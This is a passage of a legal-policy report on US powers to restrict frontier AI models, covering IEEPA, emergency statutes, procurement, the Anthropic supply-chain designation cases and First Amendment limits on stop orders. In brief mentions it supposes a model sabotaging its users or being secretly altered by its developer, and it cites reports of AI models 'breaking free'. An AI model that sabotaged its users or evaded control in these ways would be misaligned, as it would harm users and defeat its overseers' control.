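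IEEPA could also help with that identification problem. President Biden's 2023 AI order used it to direct the Commerce Department to require cloud companies to verify foreign customers and report those renting enough computing power to train a powerful model. He did not need to declare a new emergency because he relied on one that President Obama had declared over cyberattacks in 2015. A similar rule for model developers, if in place before a crisis, would let officials restrict foreign access without shutting off American users.

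### The Berman Amendment

The Berman Amendment, which Congress added to IEEPA in 1988, exempts "information or informational materials", including publications, films and artworks. In 2020 Trump used IEEPA to try to ban new downloads of TikTok, a Chinese-owned video app. The government said it was regulating only business dealings, but a federal judge in Washington blocked the ban because it probably restricted informational materials and personal communications. Congress passed a separate law aimed at the app in 2024.

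Legion LegalTech, the Anthropic customer that sued over the June controls, also invoked the amendment. Its argument is strongest for ordinary conversation, since someone in Toronto who asks a model about contract law is receiving information, much as a reader of an American textbook would.

The government could point out that Treasury's sanctions rules exempt only material that already exists, whereas a model writes its reply after the user asks. It could add that breaking into a network is not the same as informing a user. The exemption also does not cover material controlled to prevent weapons proliferation or terrorism, though this helps the government more with a model that can design pathogens than with one that finds software flaws. The law on model weights is also unsettled, according to the Institute for Law & AI. A ban on all foreign use of a chatbot would therefore carry a serious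 risk of losing in court, while an order against selling automated hacking services abroad would be easier to defend.

### The 2026 tariff ruling

In 2025 Trump declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits, and used IEEPA to impose tariffs on imports from nearly every country. He relied on its power to "regulate" the "importation" of foreign property. On 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court held by six votes to three, in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs.

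Chief Justice John Roberts began with the text of the key provision, which lists nine verbs, such as "investigate", "regulate" and "prohibit", but does not mention tariffs or duties. A tariff is a tax, and the Constitution gives Congress the power to tax. The government could not point to any statute in which a power to regulate included a power to tax. IEEPA also lets the president regulate exports, and the Constitution forbids taxing them, so the government's reading would have made part of the Act unconstitutional. No earlier president had read the Act as allowing tariffs.

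Roberts and two other justices in the majority also applied the major questions doctrine and refused to exempt emergency laws from it. They repeated a warning from the 1952 steel seizure case that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies". The majority's other three justices thought ordinary statutory interpretation was enough.

A ban on foreign access to a model is easier to fit into IEEPA than a tariff, because "prohibit" is one of the nine verbs. A rule requiring federal approval before a developer releases any model would be much harder to fit, because it would regulate domestic business, and no president has used IEEPA that way. The Civitas Institute, a research centre at the University of Texas, argues that neither the Defense Production Act nor the existing emergency laws authorize the president to vet models before release. The ruling supports that view but doesn't settle every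 case. Justice Neil Gorsuch noted that some of his colleagues in the majority had read other emergency statutes broadly in the past, and the dissenters wanted to exempt foreign affairs from the major questions doctrine. An order against a well-documented foreign threat might therefore attract votes from both groups.

The timing of the case matters as much to a developer as the result. Lower courts ruled against the tariffs but paused their own decisions, so the tariffs stayed in force until the Supreme Court ruled, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). By then, some had lasted about a year. Developers now replace their leading models within months, so one that won its case after a year might regain the right to sell a model that was already obsolete.

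Frazier (2026) warns in *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers* that fear of catastrophic AI risk could make officials comfortable using emergency powers before any emergency occurs. A warning about a model's capabilities raises this concern because the harm has not happened yet. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) allows a president to act against a threat without waiting for an attack, but the emergency declaration could then remain in force for years after the developer had fixed the problem.

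### The 2019 order on foreign technology

In May 2019 Trump used IEEPA to declare an emergency over foreign adversaries' ability to exploit weaknesses in American communications and information technology. His Executive Order 13873 lets Commerce block deals involving technology from companies that a foreign adversary owns, controls or has jurisdiction over. In June 2024 Commerce used the order to ban the Russian company Kaspersky from selling antivirus software in the United States and, after a grace period, from updating copies already in use.

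Commerce could treat a Chinese AI service the same way. It could also try to stop American companies from offering Chinese open-weight models to customers, though Americans who had already downloaded the weights would keep them. The order gives Commerce no comparable power over Anthropic or OpenAI, which are not under a foreign adversary's control. Harvard Law Review adds that the order would also have been a poor basis for the June controls, because it targets imports and those controls restricted foreigners' access to American models.

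### Closing the data centres

Section 606(c) of the Communications Act of 1934 comes closest to an off switch. After proclaiming a war or national emergency, the president may close or take over devices that emit radio waves within a wide range of frequencies and could serve as navigational aids beyond five miles. Congress added the navigation wording in 1951 because it feared that enemy aircraft could steer by American radio signals.

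Many modern computers technically fit this description, according to the Institute for Law & AI. If a court agreed, the president could close the data centres that run a model, cutting off Americans as well as foreigners. But some servers may not qualify because they send data through optical fibre. The institute thinks the power is unlikely to be used against AI, which would be unprecedented. The tariff ruling makes it even riskier to base such a broad power on an old phrase. Closing a data centre would also interrupt every other service that runs there, perhaps including those used by hospitals and banks.

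### Two secrecy laws

The Invention Secrecy Act and the Atomic Energy Act do not require an emergency, but people sometimes suggest them as models for controlling dangerous AI research. Under the Invention Secrecy Act, defence agencies can review a patent application and have the Patent Office order the inventor to keep the invention secret. The order lasts up to a year and is renewable, and the inventor can claim compensation. Developers protect model weights as trade secrets rather than patents, so this law gives officials almost nothing to act on. An order covering a patent application for a training method would prevent publication of the method, but the company could probably go on running the model.

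The Atomic Energy Act has a wider rule that restricts information about the design of nuclear weapons and the production of nuclear material, no matter who produces the information. Lawyers call this information "born secret". If a model could write out a workable nuclear bomb design, the government could argue that the reply was restricted data, and perhaps that the model's weights contained restricted data too. The rule does not cover cyberattacks or pathogens, the subjects of most warnings so far.

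Congress could write a similar rule for AI. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) recommends exempting both model licensing and research classification from the usual public consultation so that they can keep up with the technology. Any such rule would have to survive the courts' hostility to prior restraint (government orders that forbid expression in advance). It would also burden developers, because much of their research happens in private laboratories with many foreign staff, who might lose access to their own work overnight.

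### How the powers compare

| Power | Could it stop an American model for American users? | Speed | Duration | Who can end it | What a court would ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEEPA | Only if the developer cannot separate out foreign users | Same day | One year, renewable without limit | The president, or Congress over a likely veto | Does a foreigner have an interest in the property? Is it informational material? |
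| Executive Order 13873 | No | Usually months | Until Commerce lifts the ban or the emergency ends | Commerce, the president, or Congress over a likely veto | Does a foreign adversary control the supplier? |
| Communications Act, section 606(c) | Perhaps, by closing data centres | Same day | As long as the emergency | The president, or Congress over a likely veto | Is a server the kind of device Congress meant? |
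| Invention Secrecy Act | No | After a patent application | Up to one year, renewable | The agency that requested secrecy | Does the government owe compensation? |
| Atomic Energy Act | Only for nuclear secrets | Automatic | Until officials declassify the information | The Energy Department, or Congress by statute | Does the information concern nuclear weapons or material? |

Since 2001, IEEPA has also let the government show classified evidence to a judge without showing it to the other side. The federal benchmark for frontier models is classified, so a developer might have to challenge an order without seeing the test results behind it.

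### What needs no emergency

On the day a warning arrives, officials can brief the people most exposed, as they did with the banks over Mythos Preview. They can also raise alert levels. In February 2022, as Russia prepared to invade Ukraine, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) urged American companies to watch their networks more closely and report suspicious activity sooner. Health officials can alert hospitals to look for unusual illnesses.

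Prosecutors can charge people who misuse a model under existing law. Breaking into a computer is a crime whatever tool the attacker uses, and the federal ban on biological weapons covers attempts, so police can act before anyone finishes a weapon. These laws punish the user and leave the model available to everyone else. They do little to stop hackers in countries that will not extradite them. They also rarely apply to the developer, because the weapons laws require knowing conduct and a company that sells a general-purpose model usually does not know what a particular customer is planning.

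The government has the most control over its own computers. CISA can order civilian federal agencies to install a patch or disconnect a product. In December 2020, after Russian hackers had hidden malicious code in updates to SolarWinds' network software, CISA told agencies to disconnect the affected versions by noon the next day. It could use the same power to remove a dangerous AI model from those agencies' systems, but private customers could keep using the model.

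## Procurement and contract leverage

Federal agencies buy AI for soldiers, tax officials and public health staff, and they pay contractors who use AI in their own work. As a customer, the government can put conditions in a contract, decide which products agencies may choose from, or stop buying. It can also declare a supplier a security risk, which shuts the supplier out of some federal work. In 2026 the Trump administration used all of these tools against Anthropic to try to remove the company's limits on its model, but a government worried about a dangerous model could use them to ask for more limits.

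### What a buyer can demand

American law gives the government wide freedom to choose its suppliers. In *Perkins v. Lukens Steel* (1940), steel companies challenged the minimum wages that the Labor Department required of government suppliers. The Supreme Court refused to let them sue, because the government, like any buyer, may decide whom it deals with and on what terms. The wage rule had nothing to do with the quality of the steel, so a contract term can serve a wider public purpose.

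Agencies already use contracts to influence how models behave. In July 2025 President Trump ordered them to require that the language models they buy be truthful and ideologically neutral. A supplier that violates this requirement may have to pay for its model's removal.

Suppliers must also get onto approved lists, and approval is much slower than removal. A cloud service normally needs a security authorisation before agencies can use it, and a company needs a clearance before it can handle classified work. Anthropic's Top Secret clearance took 18 months of vetting, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). On 27 February 2026, the day Trump told agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, the General Services Administration announced that it would immediately suspend all of the company's models from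 its shared AI platform.

An agency can stop buying from a supplier. For serious misconduct or failure to perform, it can also suspend or debar the supplier, which bars the company from new federal contracts for a time. The supplier normally gets notice and a chance to respond. Other contractors then need a compelling reason to give it subcontracts worth more than $45,000, except for off-the-shelf products. Reporting a dangerous capability is not misconduct, so debarment is a poor response to such a report.

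### The two designation laws

Two US statutes allow the government to designate a supplier a supply-chain risk, which is a finding that the supplier endangers national security. Congress wrote the older one, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, because it feared that a global computer industry would let enemies plant malicious code in military systems. The newer one, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018.

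| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | The defence secretary and the heads of the armed services' departments | The head of any executive agency |
| Whose conduct creates the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct covered | Sabotage, maliciously adding an unwanted function, or otherwise subverting a system | Sabotage, maliciously adding an unwanted function, extracting data, or otherwise manipulating a product |
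| What the exclusion covers | National security systems and technology bought for them | The agency's purchases of information technology more generally, including through contractors |
| Advance notice to the supplier | The statute does not require it | 30 days to reply, unless national security is urgent |
| Where the supplier can sue | A federal district court | Only the federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit |

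Under both laws, officials must notify Congress and find in writing that the exclusion is necessary and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. Pentagon regulations for section 3252 also require a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence. *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026) explains that a supplier excluded under the 2018 law has 60 days to go to court.

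Neither statute lets officials forbid a contractor from using the supplier for work unrelated to the government. Congress itself imposed that kind of ban in a separate 2018 law, which bars agencies from contracting with a company that relies on certain equipment from the Chinese firms Huawei and ZTE, even if the company uses it only for private customers.

### From a contract term to a designation

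American intelligence and defence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, and since March 2025 they have had a special version, Claude Gov. Claude Gov's terms were looser than those for ordinary customers and allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence, but they always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic could not enforce these limits by technical means because it could not see what the military asked the model to do.

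In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing Claude's use on a new military AI platform, and the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit all lawful uses. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on autonomous warfare and some forms of surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that AI enabled forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

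Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the Pentagon's negotiations, also complained that officials would have to call Anthropic in real time to get one of the exceptions its leaders had offered in December. He was troubled, too, that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation abroad. Press reports linked the question to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Michael wrote that the episode raised "material doubts as to whether they would cause their software to stop working". Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding, and Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that the company did not object to that use.

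Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and threatened a designation or the use of the Defense Production Act. He also praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other suppliers would never hold a veto over the department.

Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, Trump directed every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave some of them up to six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation on social media and added that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, this ban would have stopped an aircraft manufacturer from using Claude to write advertisements for its civilian planes.

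On 2 March, after the announcement, Michael wrote the risk memorandum supporting the designation. Hegseth signed the formal decision the next day, and Anthropic received it on 4 March. That morning Michael emailed Amodei about a revised contract and said, "I think we are very close here." The Pentagon then ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

### The California ruling

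Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because each designation law provides for review in a different court. In San Francisco it challenged the section 3252 designation, Trump's order and Hegseth's ban on commercial activity. Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked all three on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August.

Much of the case concerned whether Anthropic could interfere with a model that the military was already using. In his memorandum, Michael warned that the company could disable Claude or alter its behaviour during an operation. Anthropic submitted evidence that it could not access a deployed model. To change one, it had to train a replacement, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers tested each new model before approving it. The government offered no evidence to the contrary and instead argued that Anthropic might secretly corrupt a future version.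 Lin answered that many technology suppliers could try this, and that the Pentagon controlled when it installed a new model.

The government also argued that it would have made the same decision if Anthropic had refused the contract term quietly. Lin disagreed and held that officials had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its speech. She pointed out that the two restrictions had been in place for two years while the Pentagon praised Claude and granted clearances. The record contained no mention of a supply-chain risk from before the dispute became public. Michael complained in his memorandum that Anthropic had engaged "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government had told the court it would worry about tampering regardless of its contractual rights, and Lin took this to mean that Anthropic could not have avoided punishment by signing.

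Lin found that the designation also did not meet the requirements of section 3252. She read the statute as aimed at covert acts such as sabotage, whereas Anthropic had stated its limits openly. Hegseth had asserted that no less intrusive measure would work, but the record included no discussion of alternatives. The risk assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract, rather than from the under secretary for intelligence. Lin also held that the government should have given Anthropic notice and a chance to reply before acting, because officials had shown no emergency. The government conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth's ban on commercial activity.

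The government's own conduct was the strongest evidence against it. Lin cited its threat to use the Defense Production Act, which implied that Claude was essential, as well as talks in April about using Anthropic's new Mythos model for sensitive work and press reports that the National Security Agency had begun to deploy it. A buyer may want a product and still distrust its supplier, but that does not explain why contractors had to stop buying from Anthropic for purposes unrelated to the military.

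Lin rejected Anthropic's separate claim that Trump's order breached the separation of powers. She wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose its AI supplier, so her ruling protected Anthropic from punishment but did not entitle it to a contract.

### The D.C. Circuit ruling

The challenge to the designation under the 2018 law went directly to the D.C. Circuit. On 8 April a three-judge panel refused to suspend the exclusion while the case continued. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the panel weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing how the military obtains AI during an active conflict.

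At the hearing on 19 May, the government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, said that the main issue was trust and that there was a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Kelly Dunbar, for Anthropic, replied that a department that did not trust the model could simply stop buying it. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reported that he also said a designation damages a company's reputation in a way that an ordinary refusal to buy does not.

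On 25 September the panel upheld the exclusion by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the 2018 law requires no bad motive. The law covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function, and Anthropic shapes what Claude will and will not do each time it trains a new version. Katsas accepted that Anthropic did this "with noble intentions" but wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic's inability to access a deployed model did not decide the case, because the Pentagon cannot keep using old models indefinitely.

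The majority accepted that Hegseth could make "a clean break" instead of examining every use of Claude by every contractor. It held that any error in notice was harmless because the Pentagon had sent Anthropic its supporting documents on 19 March and considered the company's reply before refusing in June to change the decision. On free speech, it found that the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term it considered essential, not for supporting AI regulation.

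Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She concluded that "manipulate" covers only deliberate and deceptive interference, because the statute lists it alongside sabotage and malicious functions. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Pentagon's demands "or risk being designated a national security threat".

Henderson's reading fits the list of verbs better and avoids a strange result. Under the majority's reading, almost any AI developer could be a supply-chain risk, because every developer decides through training what its model will refuse. But the majority's reading fits the phrase "any person" better, since Congress chose that phrase eight years after writing "adversary" into the earlier law. The breadth of the majority's reading also worries other suppliers. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, complained in *D.C. Circuit's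 Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves contractors uncertain.

### Why both rulings can stand

The two courts reviewed different decisions under different laws. Lin asked whether Anthropic was an adversary that might subvert a national security system, and the D.C. Circuit asked whether any person might manipulate a product. The appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition. Only the appeals court can review exclusions under the 2018 law, so Lin could not have cancelled that exclusion.

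The courts disagree about the government's motive. Lin found that it acted because of Anthropic's public criticism, while the majority in Washington found that it acted because Anthropic refused to sign. One reason for the difference is that Lin was also judging Trump's and Hegseth's social media posts, which directly attacked the company's ideology. Another is that she required the government to show that it would have acted the same way without the criticism, and found its evidence too weak.

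The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work on them, but other agencies may still buy Claude, and contractors may use it for their private business. The 2018 law also allows exclusion orders that cover several agencies. Early in the dispute, the law firm Wiley noted in *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk Designation* that the government had issued no such order against Anthropic.

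On 13 October Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Leon Panetta, a former director of the CIA, and other former national security officials supported the request. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticised the panel for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably take the case, because in three major cases since 2018 it has reversed panels that sided with the executive. The request was still pending in mid-November, and the government was expected to appeal against Lin's ruling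 (Axios, 2026, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*), so neither ruling is final.

### How much money is at stake

In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That summer it gave Google, OpenAI and xAI agreements with the same maximum. Fortune, citing a securities filing, reported that Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, or about $185 million a day. At that rate, Anthropic takes in the maximum value of its two-year agreement in a little over a day.

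The contract ceiling, spread evenly, comes to $25 million a quarter, or about 0.15% of the company's third-quarter revenue. A company can give up that much to avoid a condition it dislikes. The ceiling was a larger share of Anthropic's revenue when it signed, because the company was much smaller then.

The threat is greater when the government also controls what its contractors buy. Anthropic estimated that if all the February and March measures took full effect, it would lose 50% to 100% of its revenue from defence contractors and other military-related customers, and "multiple billions of dollars" in total in 2026. Even $2 billion would be 20 times the agreement's average annual ceiling of $100 million, and about 12% of the company's third-quarter revenue.

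Anthropic had an interest in a high estimate, but customers do seem to have been nervous. More than 100 business customers contacted the company about the measures. One partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract switched to another developer's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, a civilian agency. Trade associations told the court that their members had ended contracts and faced rebuilding products that contained Claude.

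Most of the estimated loss depended on the ban on commercial activity, which had no legal basis. The lawful exclusion is much weaker. The D.C. Circuit never suspended it, so it was in force throughout the quarter in which Anthropic earned $17 billion. Anthropic might have earned more without the exclusion, but it did not make the company accept the Pentagon's terms. A broad threat can still do harm before a court stops it. Lin acted within a month, but contractors were already reconsidering their use of Claude by then.

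### Could a contract require safety?

The Pentagon's tests of each new Claude model are the clearest example of a safety check tied to a purchase. The department and its cloud providers give the model prompts that resemble real tasks and compare its answers with those of other models and of people. Anthropic does not run or supervise the tests. If a model fails, the department does not have to install it. But the tests are meant to check whether the model is safe and reliable for the Pentagon's purposes, so a model could pass them and still help a member of the public build a weapon.

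Civilian agencies have a similar duty. In April 2025 the White House budget office told them to test "high-impact" AI before using it and to stop using systems that did not meet minimum standards. High-impact uses are those that seriously affect people's rights or safety, such as decisions about benefits. This rule also covers how an agency uses a model, so it might not apply to a dangerous capability that the agency never uses.

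Contracts can include mitigations too. When Anthropic's talks with the Pentagon collapsed, OpenAI announced its own deal, which reportedly included a "safety layer". In a memo to his staff, Amodei called it "safety theater". He was criticising a rival, and outsiders cannot judge whether he was right without the details.

*As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported in August 2026 that the White House and AI companies were working on secret safety measures, and that companies were pitching ideas to keep receiving federal contracts. This suggests that suppliers connect safety with sales, but no published federal clause makes a purchase depend on how safe the developer's public models are.

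Officials could write a contract that requires the supplier to tell the agency as soon as a model crosses a danger threshold, give government testers access before release, and keep agreed safeguards on the public version. The notice and access terms should be fairly easy to defend, because an agency has an obvious interest in knowing the risks of a product it relies on. The term about the public version is harder to defend, because it regulates sales to other customers. In 2021 President Biden required federal contractors to have their staff vaccinated against COVID-19, and three federal appeals courts blocked the rule, largely because they doubted that procurement law gave the president that power.

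A developer could also satisfy a government clause without changing its public product. Claude Gov already has different safeguards and terms from the ordinary Claude. If an agency asked only for a safer government version, the developer could supply one and release the riskier model to everyone else. The clause would have to cover the public version expressly to influence it, and the developer might then turn down the contract.

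Designation is a poor fit for most warnings. Both statutes protect the government's own systems from tampering, but a warning about a pathogen or a cyberattack concerns what customers could do with the model. The D.C. Circuit's broad reading helps officials only if they can argue that the developer might interfere with the product. They could perhaps argue this about a company that refused to let the government test its updates, which might contain hidden changes. The 2018 law may not cover a model that sabotages its users without anyone intending it, because the law addresses the risk that a "person" will act.

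Refusing to buy a model also takes it away from people who may need it for defence. After Trump's order, the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the country's nuclear weapons, told its teams to pause work that used Claude. Within weeks, other agencies were preparing to use Mythos Preview to find flaws in software. They would lose that benefit if they refused to buy a model because it was good at hacking.

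The dispute may also have harmed safety by encouraging other developers to put fewer limits on their models, since the government punished a supplier for keeping its limits. Thirty-eight employees of major AI companies told Lin's court that the government's measures would discourage professional debate about the technology's risks. A future administration could promise to reward safeguards, but developers would have little reason to rely on that promise. The Pentagon had worked under Anthropic's two restrictions for about two years before Hegseth changed the policy with a memorandum.

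## Constitutional obstacles to a US stop order

A developer that receives a stop order can challenge it in federal court, as Anthropic challenged the Pentagon's designation. A judge would normally ask whether officials had authority to issue the order before considering free speech, fair procedure or compensation. No American court has ruled on an order to delay or withdraw a frontier model because of its capabilities, so lawyers argue from older cases about steel mills, encryption software, a magazine article on the hydrogen bomb and film censorship.

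### Authority

The main precedent is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), in which the Supreme Court ruled six to three against President Truman's seizure of most of the country's steel mills. On 8 April 1952, a few hours before a planned steelworkers' strike, Truman ordered the commerce secretary to take over the mills. He told Congress the next morning, and Congress did nothing. The government admitted that it was not relying on any statute, and called the seizure procedure in the Defense Production Act "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming" for the crisis. Justice Hugo Black wrote for the Court that the president carries out laws and does not make them.

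Judges today rely more on Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion in *Youngstown* than on the majority opinion. Jackson sorted presidential actions by what Congress had done. The president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised the action and weakest when he acts against the will of Congress. When Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, the president acts in a "zone of twilight", where the result depends more on circumstances than on legal theory.

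A stop order could fall into any of these categories. An order barring an American developer from selling to Chinese military intelligence would have clear support in the export laws. An order keeping a new model from the American public would probably fall into the twilight zone, because no federal statute deals directly with the release of frontier models. An order would fall into the weakest category if officials skipped a procedure that Congress had prescribed, as critics suspected they had with the June 2026 export controls.

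The government could answer with the opinion of Justice Tom Clark, who wrote that when Congress has laid down no procedure for an emergency, the president's power to act "depends upon the gravity of the situation confronting the nation". Clark voted against Truman because Congress had provided ways to handle a strike, including an 80-day court order against it. Congress has provided no such procedure for a model that is hours from release and could help someone make a pathogen.

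A challenger would reply that Congress has passed many laws on emergencies, exports and defence production without granting a power over domestic releases. The Court in *Youngstown* also counted it against Truman that Congress had in 1947 rejected a proposal for emergency seizures. Clark's reasoning would therefore best support an order lasting a few days while the president asks Congress to decide what happens next. The three dissenters stressed that Truman had left the final decision to Congress.

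Even an order based on a statute has to satisfy the major questions doctrine. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court relied on the doctrine to reject a climate plan that would have shifted electricity generation away from coal. The environmental agency could set emission standards for power plants, but the Court required clear authorisation from Congress for a plan that could restructure the whole energy market. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) have "no doubt" that the doctrine would apply to an approval system for AI, an industry that attracted more than $100 billion in private investment in 2024. Since *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), judges have also had to interpret statutes for themselves instead of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading.

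Officials could argue that a one-month order against one model is nothing like a plan for a whole industry. This is a good argument for the first order, but it weakens with each new one. The Center for American Progress already describes the administration's measures as "the functional equivalent of a licensing regime". Officials could also argue that national security deserves an exception, though the Court's tariff ruling makes that argument harder to rely on. Courts would probably uphold a short order against a single model under a statute whose words plainly cover the case, but a general rule that developers need approval before release would require a new act of Congress.

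### Code as speech

The First Amendment forbids laws "abridging the freedom of speech", so a developer using it to challenge a stop order would have to show that its model, or what the model produces, counts as speech. The closest precedents come from the 1990s, when the government treated strong encryption software as a military item and required a licence to export it.

Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle. Posting it online counted as an export and required a license. In 1999 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that source code is speech because programmers use it to explain ideas to one another, and that the licensing rules were an unlawful prior restraint. The ruling did not extend to object code, the version that computers run. The full court then agreed to rehear the case and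 withdrew the opinion, and the government loosened its rules before the court ruled again. The 1999 opinion therefore does not bind judges, though they can still find its reasoning persuasive.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs for his course on computers and the law. The Sixth Circuit agreed in 2000 that source code is protected, but said judges must also consider what the code does. It sent the case back without deciding whether the rules were valid.

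Eric Corley, who published a magazine for hackers, posted a program that unlocked DVDs so that people could copy them. A copyright law banned such tools. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit accepted that the program was partly expressive but upheld an order against posting it, because the law was aimed at what the program did. That makes the ruling more useful to the government than Bernstein's case. In 2008 a federal court in Arizona likewise refused to dismiss charges against an engineer accused of illegally exporting software that simulated nuclear reactions.

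Model weights have a weaker claim to First Amendment protection than any of these programs, because no human writes them and hardly anyone can read them. *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024) argues that weights work mainly as instructions for a machine, which makes them more like object code. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* reaches the same conclusion about SB 1047, a California safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. Another Lawfare article argues that language models deserve the strongest protection because, unlike other software, they are models of "pure speech".

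The comparison with object code seems more likely to persuade a judge, at least for the weights. A developer that publishes weights is giving people a tool, and few of them will learn anything by reading the numbers. But people write the accompanying training code and research paper for other people to read, so an order that also covered those would conflict directly with the reasoning in Bernstein's case.

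### The replies of a hosted model

Users of a hosted model receive text, which looks much more like speech. The law professor Peter Salib argues that this text has no protected speaker, because the model can produce opinions that neither its developer nor its user holds. He would still give AI some protection, as the law does for loudspeakers and other communication tools.

Barthold (2026), in *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence*, relies on the rights of listeners. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans ask the post office to deliver communist propaganda from abroad. Americans had a right to receive it, whatever rights its foreign authors had. Barthold also argues that developers make expressive choices when they train a model, as social media companies do when they arrange posts. The Court protected such choices in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024),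 but Justice Amy Coney Barrett questioned whether the protection would hold if a company left the decisions to an AI system. The listener argument is stronger against a stop order, because millions of people would lose access to lawful conversation at once.

The government can still win the case if it loses this argument. Judges apply strict scrutiny to rules that target speech because of its content, so the government must show a compelling interest and a narrowly designed rule. They apply intermediate scrutiny to rules that burden speech as a side effect of another aim. Such a rule must serve an important purpose and must not burden speech much more than necessary.

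Officials would therefore say that they were acting against hacking, not conversation. In 1986 the Supreme Court let New York authorities close a bookshop because of prostitution on the premises, since the law they were enforcing had nothing to do with books. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025) it upheld a law that required the app's Chinese owner to sell it or lose the American market. The app had about 170 million American users, but the Court applied intermediate scrutiny and deferred to the government's judgement that Chinese access to their data was a danger. That case rested on an act of Congress and a long record of evidence, so it would be less help to an official who had only a letter and a secret test result.

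Blocking a model's help with attacks may count as a content-based restriction on speech, because a filter has to examine what the request says. Even then, the government could cite *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), where the Court upheld a ban on giving terrorist groups expert advice, including advice on peaceful negotiation. The government did not have to show that the groups in the case were about to attack the United States. Mark and Scher think an order aimed at biological weapons would fit this precedent better than one aimed at loss of control, which a judge might find too speculative.

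An order to block replies that help people break into networks would probably survive a constitutional challenge. An order to withdraw the whole model is more open to challenge when a smaller remedy would work. In the June dispute, a judge would have asked why officials had not just demanded the classifier that Anthropic later added. Demands about a model's opinions would be the hardest to defend. *Who Writes the AI Constitution?* (Frazier 2026) points out that rules about the documents in which developers set out a model's values conflict with the First Amendment.

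Private testing raises the fewest problems, because a developer that runs a model on its own computers is not yet publishing anything. An order to encrypt the weights, pause a test or limit staff access would regulate conduct rather than speech. An order that also stopped researchers from publishing results would be harder to defend. Orders to hand over information carry some risk too, since Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026) warn in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* that laws forcing AI companies to disclose information may violate the First Amendment. A confidential report to government testers should be easier to defend than a compulsory public statement.

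### Forbidding publication in advance

If a court decides that a model is speech, a stop order becomes a prior restraint. The Supreme Court's *New York Times Co. v. United States* (1971) begins from "a heavy presumption" against any prior restraint. The government had asked judges to stop the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War. Four days after hearing the case, the justices ruled six to three that the newspapers could publish.

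The justices in the majority wrote separately and applied different tests. Justice Potter Stewart thought some of the documents should stay secret, but he could not say that disclosure would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". Justice William Brennan allowed no restraint based on "surmise or conjecture" and required proof that publication would inevitably cause something like the loss of a troopship already at sea.

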